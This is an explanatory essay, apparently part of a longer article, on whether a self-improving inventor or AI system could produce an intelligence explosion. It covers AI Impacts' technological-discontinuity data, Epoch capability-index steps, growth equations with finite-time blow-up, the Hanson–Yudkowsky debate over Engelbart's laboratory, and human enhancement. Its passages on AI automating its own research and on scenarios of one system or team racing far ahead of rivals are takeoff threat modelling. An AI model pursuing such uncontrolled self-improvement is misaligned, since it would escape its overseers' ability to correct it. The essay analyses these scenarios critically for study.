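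Engineers can often push one feature a long way if they neglect the others. AI Impacts separated trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, from trends in how well a product did its main job. Counting doubtful cases, 32 of the 39 large jumps were in the 16 feature trends, and none were in the six performance trends. The inventor's device has to do its main job extremely well, so the performance trends are the closer comparison, although six is a very small sample.

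Other jumps do involve thresholds of the sort Yudkowsky described. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly very far. Aeroplanes got steadily faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, until one had a range of 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner. An amplifier could arrive in the same way if brain interfaces improved for years without being useful to engineers and then passed some minimum standard. But people who followed aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, and Alcock and Brown had several competitors preparing for the same flight.

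Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Weight for weight, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The threshold for a chain reaction helps explain this jump. But it took the Manhattan Project, which cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, rather than one person at a workstation. A participant in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that people give the physics too much credit, because someone also had to produce the uranium and plutonium on a large scale. Another participant disagreed, and objected to choosing whichever time window and measure fit the story.

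Individuals mattered more in some of the other cases. Grace could find little reason for the *Great Eastern* except that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. She also suspects that Cyrus Field, who kept raising money for the transatlantic telegraph after each failure, brought it forward by years.

On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of one in the next thirty years. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The results also depend on the curve the researchers fitted to the earlier data. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and it was only 11 or 13 years ahead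 of that faster trend.

Nobody can apply the method directly to a device that has never existed, because there are no earlier versions from which to calculate a rate. It is also unclear whether the device would be more like a nuclear weapon or a cotton gin. The 3 per cent figure is at best a starting point, to raise or lower for specific reasons. But the study is good evidence that technology sometimes leaps, and that a leap is not the normal result of a clever invention. Penicillin, for example, produced no jump in any of the syphilis trends that AI Impacts measured.

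Even a discovery a hundred years ahead of the trend doesn't give its inventor a hundred-year lead over rivals. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance, usually only when they are very cold. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so the 1987 jump, equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, was less than 60 degrees. Researchers were already finding related materials, and by 1988 they had raised the record by about another 30 degrees. The old trend shows how long rivals would have taken without the discovery, but they can progress faster once they know about it.

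Grace found 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump in level. Hanson told Yudkowsky in 1998 that history mainly shows sharp changes in growth rates, not in levels. Grace's findings suggest he was half right, since levels sometimes jump too, but often at the start of a faster trend.

### The largest recent steps in AI

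The AI Impacts researchers looked at two trends in AI and found no result that was even ten years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a counterexample, saying it had broken the trend in Go with very little new technology.

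There are now better figures for AI in general. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that combines the results of nearly 40 tests. A model gets more credit for doing well on tests on which other capable models do poorly. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

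According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of these, o1-mini, raised the record by more than any other model in Epoch's figures for March 2023 to August 2026. It scored 136.6, which was 6.6 points above the previous best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the current rate, a gain of that size would take slightly less than six months. o1-mini came nearly three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was about three months ahead of that rate.

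The comparison supports the case for smooth progress less strongly if it uses the rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year. At that rate, the step represents ten months of progress, and o1-mini was about seven months early. The score is also uncertain, and its 90 per cent interval allows for a gain of three to eight points. OpenAI's o1 added another six points in December 2024. No later record-holder in these figures gained much more than three points, which is less than three months of progress.

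Steps may have been slightly larger before then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has estimates going back to December 2021. In these, GPT-3.5 beat the previous best model by almost nine points, and GPT-4 added another seven a year later. Each gain equaled about a year of progress at the time. However, the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* recommends caution with anything before 2023.

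No step in these figures comes close to ten years of progress, let alone a hundred. The more lasting change was that the rate of progress almost doubled in 2024, to about 15 points a year. Reasoning models resemble the new superconductors in that they gave their developer a modest jump, and then the whole field moved faster.

However, an average of 40 tests can hide a leap in one ability, just as an average across all board games would have hidden AlphaGo's leap in Go. The result also depends on which tests are chosen. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on this kind of work, though only about a year of earlier results was available for comparison.

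The size of the steps also depends on how often companies release models. A company that publishes an improved model every two months will produce many small steps, while one that made the same progress in private and published once a year would produce a few large ones. A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of usefulness. Epoch AI notes that on some tests a small increase in the index goes with a large increase in the expected score. Designing a better amplifier is, at most, a small part of what the 40 tests measure, so an AI system could go from useless to very useful at it while its overall score rose by only two or three points.

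## The arithmetic of a self-improving loop

Even a modest first device could eventually give its inventor large gains in intelligence if each improvement brought the next one much sooner. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* illustrates how fast this might go. Computer speeds double about every two years, he wrote, because researchers keep making them faster. Suppose computers as capable as people take over that research and need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling also takes them two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The waits of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

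The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made much the same argument in 1985. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes Solomonoff's fuller model, which includes spending on intelligent machines. If computing power per dollar doubles every four years with human researchers alone, and a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole existing research community, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the money, it takes 21 or 22 years.

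In September 1998, Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's passage on the Extropians list and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, though he doubted that more research effort shortens the doubling time in proportion. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He said that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever or the machines would have exactly the same abilities as people. He had called the scenario pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

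He estimated that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after a transhuman intelligence appeared. He based this range on what he called his "amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures", not on this sum, and its upper end is almost 9,000 times its lower end.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would make growth exponential, doubling at regular intervals, but not why it would be explosive. Either is possible, depending on how quickly the work gets harder.

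### When each step is harder than the last

In Yudkowsky's example, every doubling needs the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each new device multiplies the inventor's ability by *a*, and that each device needs *d* times as much work as the last. Each step then takes *d*/*a* times as long as the one before. If *d* is smaller than *a*, the steps get shorter, and an endless series of them takes a finite total time, equal to the length of the first step divided by (1 − *d*/*a*).

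The table assumes that each device doubles her ability (*a* = 2) and that the first step takes two years. Ten steps would make her 1,024 times as able as she was at the start.

| Work needed compared with the previous step | First four steps, in years | Time for ten steps | Time for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (*d* = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much (*d* = 1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
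| Twice as much (*d* = 2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Infinite |
| Three times as much (*d* = 3) | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | Infinite |

A runaway can happen even if each device is harder to build than the last. If each device takes 50% more work than the one before, the whole process takes eight years instead of four. If the work doubles each time, it exactly cancels the gain in ability, and the result is Sullivan's steady exponential growth. If the work triples, each device is still twice as good as the last, but the seventh arrives 64 years after the start.

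Whether the total is finite or infinite matters less in practice than it seems. The endless series takes 40 years if *d* is 1.9 and infinitely long if *d* is 2.1. But the first ten steps take about 16 years in the first case and 25 in the second, and someone watching only the first two or three steps could hardly tell which case they were in.

The whole process also takes at least as long as its first step. Even in Yudkowsky's example, the total is twice the length of the first step. A takeoff can therefore finish within hours or months of the start of the first redesign only if that redesign takes no longer than that. Clemmensen's scenario at least meets this requirement, since he allowed his entity a few hours to rewrite its software. An inventor who needs a year of surgery and testing for the first redesign would take too long.

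The calculation so far assumes that every device brings the same proportional gain. If the gains shrink, ability can level off even as the steps get faster and faster. Suppose the first redesign makes the inventor 50 per cent better, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent, and so on. Her ability then approaches about 2.4 times its original level (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × …). If the first step takes two years and each later step takes half as long as the one before, she gets through infinitely many improvements in four years, but the result is a one-off gain that leaves her about 2.4 times as able as when she began.

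*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) turns this into a theorem. A loop made of separate steps reaches infinity at a definite date if, and only if, both the times its steps take add up to a finite total and the gains from those steps add up without limit. The gains can shrink, provided they don't shrink too fast. For example, gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 of them to reach a total of ten.

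### The growth equation

Economists usually describe such a loop with an equation in which progress is continuous:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *R*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of the technology, in this case the amplifier, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers or their combined output, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of improvement, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder as the technology improves.

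With a fixed research team and β above zero, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises. The loop closes when better technology increases the research input. The simplest assumption is that *R* is proportional to *A*, so that an amplifier twice as good produces twice as much research. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *g*:

*g* = *C* *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

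*C* is another constant. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, and everything depends on which exponent is larger. The usual way to compare them is the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times the technology doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research so far. There are three cases:

- If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.
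- If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and the technology grows exponentially.
- If *r* is below 1, the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

With λ equal to 1, *r* is about 1.7 if the work grows by half at every doubling, 1 if it doubles, and about 0.63 if it triples. These cases match the rows of the table.

In the first case there is also a date at which the equation reaches infinity. The growth rate itself grows at the speed (λ − β)*g*<sup>2</sup>, so its reciprocal, 1/*g*, falls in a straight line. It hits zero after a time of

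*T* = 1/((λ − β)*g*<sub>0</sub>)

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate at the start. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give numbers for AI systems that do all the research on their own software. They average rough estimates from three subfields to set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

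Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate the blow-up date from the same figures. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate of 0.154 a month, so the time to blow-up, *T*, is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. But growth speeds up, so a first doubling that starts at this rate would take only 3.94 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months. The two readings of "doubling time" give dates more than two months apart, which is a good reason not to treat either date as precise. Li and colleagues call such figures illustrations, not forecasts.

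Because 1/*g* falls linearly, the growth rate has only doubled halfway to the blow-up. In this example, the technology is then 5.9 times as good as at the start, compared with 3.6 times if growth had stayed at its initial rate. An inventor's rivals might reasonably attribute this progress to talent and a good year. Nine-tenths of the way to the blow-up, the growth rate is ten times what it was and the technology is about 370 times as good. Chan and colleagues calculate that a year's progress at the original pace would by then take about five weeks.

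Watching closely would not settle the date either. Li and colleagues also studied a version in which separate ideas arrive at random times, more often as the technology improves. As the blow-up approaches, uncertainty about the time left shrinks only in proportion to that time. An observer whose estimate could be off by half with two years left could still be off by half with two weeks left.

The equation also appears outside AI. Sandberg's survey includes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which technology improves in proportion to the number of people and to the technology they already have, while the population grows to whatever size the technology can feed. Together, these assumptions make population growth proportional to the square of the population, so the model reaches infinity at a definite date. Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical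 growth. He adds that the main question is whether a model that closely matches reality can behave this way, and he found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

The assumption that research input rises in proportion to *A* is the weakest one for a human inventor. It is fairly natural for a program, because if new software needs half as much computing power to do the same work, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same machines. A human inventor can't copy herself, so she depends on becoming more capable. Chan and colleagues describe the assumption that effective research labour rises in proportion to capability as potentially questionable even for AI.

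Suppose doubling the quality of her amplifier raises her research output by only 41 per cent, so that output grows with the square root of *A*. The growth rate then depends on λ/2 − β instead of λ − β. With the same numbers, that is 0.70 − 1.01 = −0.31, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The same research problem, with the same rising difficulty, could therefore produce a runaway for software but a slowdown for a person.

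*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI, with one value of *r* for efficiency and another for capability. In that model, a finite-time blow-up occurs only if both are above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the condition can become stricter if some input, such as computing hardware, does not grow with *A*.

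### What happens instead of infinity

No device will ever be infinitely good, so an equation that reaches infinity must stop describing the world before that point. Chan and colleagues mention two reasons: people and machines have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as progress approaches physical and computational limits.

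In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. It fitted the past figures quite well, but according to Sandberg the population has not followed it since 1970.

The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen went further and ruled out such equations, arguing that a plausible model cannot allow infinite knowledge in finite time. Their model also had to avoid knowledge springing from nothing at some date in the past, which left exponential growth as the only possibility. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, yet it works very well for planets. An impossible end point shows that something will change before then, but not when it will change or how much growth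 will come first.

Growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a blow-up date. Ord gives the example of growth rates of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth on that pattern would outrun any exponential but never reach infinity. In the equation above, any acceleration leads to a blow-up because the equation uses powers of *A*. If the speed of improvement is instead proportional to *A* multiplied by its logarithm, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but *A* never blows up. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

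A quantity can also go to infinity harmlessly because of how people measure it. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake. If the system's reliability at one kind of task rises to 100 per cent, that time becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes at that task.

Ord considers one limit particularly likely, a minimum time for each trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time. He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel that distance each time. A loop with a minimum generation time can complete only a finite number of steps by any given date, so it cannot reach infinity, however large the steps are. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay in the continuous model.

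Some loops are extremely short. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, while developing a new way to make chips may take decades. But Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes a system better at research.

A finite burst might look like Yudkowsky's example with a minimum of one month for each redesign, because someone has to build and test the result. The time per doubling in speed still starts at two years and halves until it reaches that minimum, so the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when Yudkowsky's computers become infinitely fast, these are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 262,144 times as fast.

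Ord describes growth that begins at the ordinary human pace, accelerates as machines take over the research, continues at a fast but steady rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off as the technology reaches its limits. This could happen far below the limits of intelligence, since the starting design or the available data might stop progress much earlier. He also points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would deliver ten years of progress every year.

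That would be enough for the inventor to get far ahead, as long as nobody else had the same speed-up. After one year she would be nine years ahead of people working at the old pace. She does need enough room for improvement, but the loop doesn't have to reach infinity or even keep accelerating. In the example with a one-month minimum, suppose the best possible device is 1,024 times as good as the first. She reaches it in a little over four years, while rivals who keep taking two years for every doubling need twenty. If the best possible device is only four times as good, she reaches it in three years and they do in four.

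## Attempts to amplify human intelligence

A runaway needs large gains, short cycles, and gains that help someone build the next amplifier. People have been building amplifiers for more than sixty years, so we can check how well real ones meet these conditions. The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to create a loop in which each amplifier helps build the next.

### Engelbart's plan

*A Lifetime Pursuit*, Christina Engelbart's history of her father's work, dates the idea to 1951, when he had just got engaged and was wondering what to do with his career. He had seen information appear on a screen as a radar technician in the US Navy, and he began to imagine people "flying around" among their own ideas on a display. A colleague at Berkeley warned him that he would be an acting assistant professor forever if he kept talking about his "wild ideas", so he left, and in 1957 he joined the Stanford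 Research Institute.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a plan to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. It aimed to do this by improving four things, which were physical tools, the language people think in, their working methods and their training. In the main example, an architect uses a computer screen to design a building on a steep hillside. He moves the whole structure about five feet, follows its future occupants through their day, and learns from the computer that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

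Engelbart doubted that intelligence was what limited people's intellectual effectiveness. He saw no reason why better tools and methods should not improve it as much as personal travel had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats.

He also saw that each gain might lead to further gains. He expected better instruments to help people form better concepts, and those concepts to help them organise more powerful ways of using the instruments. He wrote that most people who considered such tools pictured only a "one-pass improvement", in which someone does the same work with a better instrument.

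To start the loop, he recommended augmenting computer programmers first. He gave nine reasons, most of them practical. For example, a program either works or it doesn't, which makes a programmer's effectiveness fairly easy to measure. The ninth reason was that the research required a lot of programming, so every improvement would also speed up the research. A group of four to six people would develop programming tools that helped them with their own work of developing those tools.

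This is the lone inventor's plan, but with modest ambitions. It even meets the requirement that the device improve the skills used to make it.

Engelbart had wanted controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he preferred to build something quick and rough, because he thought real progress would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If nobody could see a gain after a year or so, the group could start being more scientific. This was a sensible way to run a small laboratory, but it left very little evidence of how large the gains were.

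### The laboratory and its lead

The money arrived in 1963, much of it from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), where Licklider was now funding research on the kind of partnership he had described in 1960. The first two years of ARPA support were rather unproductive. Meanwhile, NASA funded a comparison of on-screen pointing devices. Engelbart sketched one he had thought of years earlier, the engineer Bill English built it, and it performed best in the tests. It came to be called the mouse, though nobody remembers who named it.

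Engelbart called his strategy "bootstrapping". According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), this meant building a tool, testing it while still inventing it, and then refining it, which also produced quick results for the military agencies funding the work. The Computer History Museum emphasises that the idea went far beyond computers to improving how organisations innovate.

The main product was NLS ("oN-Line System"), which combined text editing, linked documents and shared work on one computer. The whole laboratory used it. Programmers also used NLS to maintain NLS itself, linking its source code to designs, bug reports and requests for changes.

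On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to more than a thousand people at a conference in San Francisco. He worked on documents in front of them for about 90 minutes, with the display projected onto a 20-foot screen, while colleagues at the laboratory joined him by video. It was the first public showing of a mouse, linked documents and on-screen video conferencing, and the audience gave him a standing ovation. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968), the paper that accompanied the demonstration, lists a shared computer with about 65,000 words of memory, roughly a fifth of a megabyte.

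The laboratory was many years ahead of ordinary offices, and it had a team, steady funding and a tool that helped to improve itself. But nothing like a takeoff followed. The laboratory had 47 people at its peak, by Christina Engelbart's count. In 1977 the institute sold the commercial rights to NLS to Tymshare, and the laboratory moved there the next year. Tymshare wanted a product more than research, and it cut the bootstrapping work. Several good researchers went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto instead and took their knowledge with them.

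About five years passed between the first ARPA money and the 1968 system, which gives a rough cycle time. If each later system had doubled the group's ability and taken half as long as the one before, the whole series would have finished by about 1973. Instead, the laboratory spent those years extending NLS and finding users for it.

The size of the gain is much harder to estimate. In *Advanced intellect-augmentation techniques*, a report for NASA from the early 1970s, Engelbart described how his staff used the tools in their normal work, to convey "a subjective impression" of the gain. He concluded that such systems would undoubtedly spread, and they did. But we can't tell from the impressions of enthusiastic users whether they were writing software 20 per cent faster or five times as fast, let alone whether the second version of the system helped them more than the first had.

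### Hanson's UberTool

In November 2008 Hanson used Engelbart's laboratory as a test case in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Tools often help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and the help is substantial, the whole set may improve very fast for a while. UberTool has found a promising set and plans to spend millions improving it in private, using each version to develop the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

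He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted only three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person he knew who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood early that computers could help improve computer tools, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team that worked on them for years, though he never suggested that his group might take over the world. Hanson argued that if a small group could ever get far ahead by this method, Engelbart's should have had a decent chance.

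Engelbart's team came nowhere near a takeoff, and its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a few missing insights were to blame. He thought that even travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. As Hanson had argued about AI in 1998, progress also takes thousands of small insights, and for tools these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

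### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the idea of Engelbart taking over the world was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading the first parts of Engelbart's 1962 report, he found the comparison more reasonable. He answered that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive" because the most important component, the human brain, stayed the same.

Yudkowsky compared the laboratory to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50 per cent faster. But the new version finds the same improvements, only sooner, so a second run makes it no faster.

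He argued that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking happens on the surface, where a computer can help. Cutting and pasting text on a screen is much easier than retyping a page. But if Engelbart overestimated the share of a writer's effort that went into fighting the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent. The writer still has to come up with good sentences and arguments, and the software can't rewrite the parts of her brain that do this.

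The size of each gain matters a great deal when gains have to compound. If each round of improvement raised ability by 20 per cent, ability would double in about four rounds, compared with about 35 rounds at 2 per cent.

Yudkowsky also thought that a small group would contribute too little to the progress that improves its tools. Suppose its first tool makes it 50 per cent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 per cent and then another of 1 per cent. The group ends up about 1.67 times as productive as before, while the outside world has perhaps a thousand times as many brains. If the group creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work adds half a per cent to the total. It can keep its tools secret and have a small advantage, or sell them and give everyone the same advantage.

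This fits the laboratory quite well. NLS could help programmers improve NLS, but it could not help them make a faster processor or cheaper memory. They had about a fifth of a megabyte of memory to work with and, like everyone else, had to wait for the electronics industry to improve the hardware.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that Engelbart had achieved something significant, since computer mice spread worldwide, but they spread slowly and broadly, as part of ordinary economic growth. He thought a sudden takeoff would require a system that could do most of the work of improving itself, which to him meant that the tool had to be a mind.

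### What one laboratory can show

Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, and he admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. The 2 per cent figure looks much too low for programming. Hanson had asked him whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. A programmer in 1950 wrote instructions in code very close to the machine's own. Later programmers have had high-level languages, automatic error checking and libraries of other people's work, and it is hard to believe that all this saves them only an hour a week.

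If the gain was large, the unchanged brain cannot fully explain the lack of a takeoff. Better tools spread to the entire industry, so nobody got far ahead with them, and programmers also took on harder problems. Computing as a whole may be the UberTool that succeeded. Engineers could not design a modern chip without the previous generation of chips. This loop now involves millions of people in many countries, and it has produced decades of rapid growth without a single winner.

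Yudkowsky and Engelbart also disagreed about what limits people. Engelbart thought the limit was rarely intelligence, so better tools and methods could help an ordinary person achieve far more. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had pictured users as clever as himself, and that no software could make the average person that clever. Licklider recorded his own work and found that preparation took up 85 per cent of his thinking time, which gives Engelbart some support. But Licklider was hardly an average user, and his record also suggests that the gains would stop once tools had taken over the preparation.

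The laboratory's fate is consistent with both Hanson's explanation and Yudkowsky's. Hanson's applies to any small team, including one made up of AI systems, while Yudkowsky's applies only as long as people do the thinking. There are also more mundane explanations, including a change of owner and the loss of good staff, and a single case isn't enough to separate these causes.

Engelbart's project counts against Clemmensen's version of the argument. In 1968 his group had much the same set-up as Clemmensen's graduate student, with more people and several years of funding. Clemmensen could reply that there was no internet for them to take over. But the earlier stage, in which a programmer uses her improved tools to make much better ones within hours, needed no network, and it didn't happen.

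### Drugs

If the unchanged brain is the problem, the obvious response is to change it. Yudkowsky thought that turning an average user into an Engelbart would very probably require rewiring the brain directly.

Stimulants are the easiest method to try. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 47 studies that had given modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) or d-amphetamine to healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Methylphenidate improved it by 0.21 on average and had its largest effect, 0.43, on recall. D-amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the average gains would be about two points for modafinil and three for methylphenidate, though the comparison is loose because the studies tested particular skills such as attention and recall.

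Even these gains may not help with hard problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers the same three drugs and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The drugs made people try harder, but the quality of their effort fell. Knapsack problems are probably closer to an inventor's work than memory tests are, because an inventor spends much of her time choosing which of many possible designs to pursue.

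A pill works within hours, but taking it again only restores the same effect. The next cycle of improvement requires a better drug, which normally takes ten years or more to develop because researchers have to find a compound and test it on people. A chemist who is 3 per cent more productive because of the pill might save a few months of that. This gain is one-off and available to anyone with a prescription.

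### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain implants have improved much faster. Willett and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Electrodes in her brain recorded her attempts to talk, and a computer turned the signals into text at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for an implant. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the computer got about one word in four wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) reported up to 97.5 per cent accuracy with another ALS patient.

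This is a wonderful result for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but people normally talk at around 160 words a minute, so an engineer with a healthy voice would communicate more slowly with the implant. Future versions may well be faster than speech, though it isn't clear how much this would help her, because slow communication is rarely what delays a difficult design. An implant that only improves communication is therefore open to the same objection as the word processor.

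A few researchers have tried to improve thinking more directly. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. They identified the patterns of activity that accompanied successful memories in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. The patients did about 35 per cent better on a memory test. But this was a small group of people with a brain disorder, and remembering pictures is very different from designing electronics.

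None of these teams tried to make a healthy person better at reasoning, no published trial seems to have done so, and the field has not yet produced the lone inventor's first device.

Improving the software that interprets an implant's signals can take only days and requires no surgery. A new generation of implants takes years, because new electrodes require manufacturing, animal tests, official approval, an operation and time to recover. If the existing electrodes limited further software improvements, the inventor would have to wait for surgery before each further step. She could speed up the design work, but not her recovery from the operation.

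### Embryo selection

Genetic selection offers larger gains in theory. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score that predicts a trait, then transfer the embryo with the highest score.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much embryo selection could raise IQ if geneticists learned to predict it well. It assumes that the predictable differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would gain about 11.5 points.

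| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

The returns fall quickly. The first ten embryos bring 11.5 points, and the next 990 bring fewer than 13 more.

Present methods also achieve much less than this. Karavani and colleagues (2019) used the genetic scores then available and found that the top-scoring embryo would have an expected IQ only about 2.5 points above the couple's average. The gain was small because the scores captured a small part of the genetic differences and couples rarely have many healthy embryos. Better data will raise the figure. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that a US company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers more than six points, by its own estimate.

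A gain of 11.5 points would be very valuable to a society that used it widely. If the whole distribution moved up by that much and kept its shape, between nine and ten times as many people would score above 145. Many of them might become excellent scientists. But they would be spread across thousands of families and hundreds of laboratories, so the result would resemble Sandberg's swell much more than Clemmensen's spike.

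### Why a twenty-year cycle is too slow

An embryo chosen today will not do research for at least twenty years, and more realistically twenty-five. The next generation will also need about twenty years to grow up, however clever these children become. More intelligent geneticists could shorten the laboratory work but not childhood, so the cycles would not keep getting shorter as they did in Yudkowsky's example of self-improving computers.

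Even a large gain per generation would produce only gradual growth. Suppose each generation were ten times as productive at research as its parents, far more than anyone has claimed for embryo selection. Over twenty years, that is an average of about 12 per cent a year. A thousandfold gain would take three generations, or sixty years. Anything that doubled every two years, as Yudkowsky assumed for computer speed, would grow about a thousandfold in the first twenty years.

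Rivals would also have plenty of time to react. A country that started five years late would be only a quarter of a generation behind, and it could copy whatever had worked. The project would be hard to hide, since it would involve thousands of parents and many schoolchildren.

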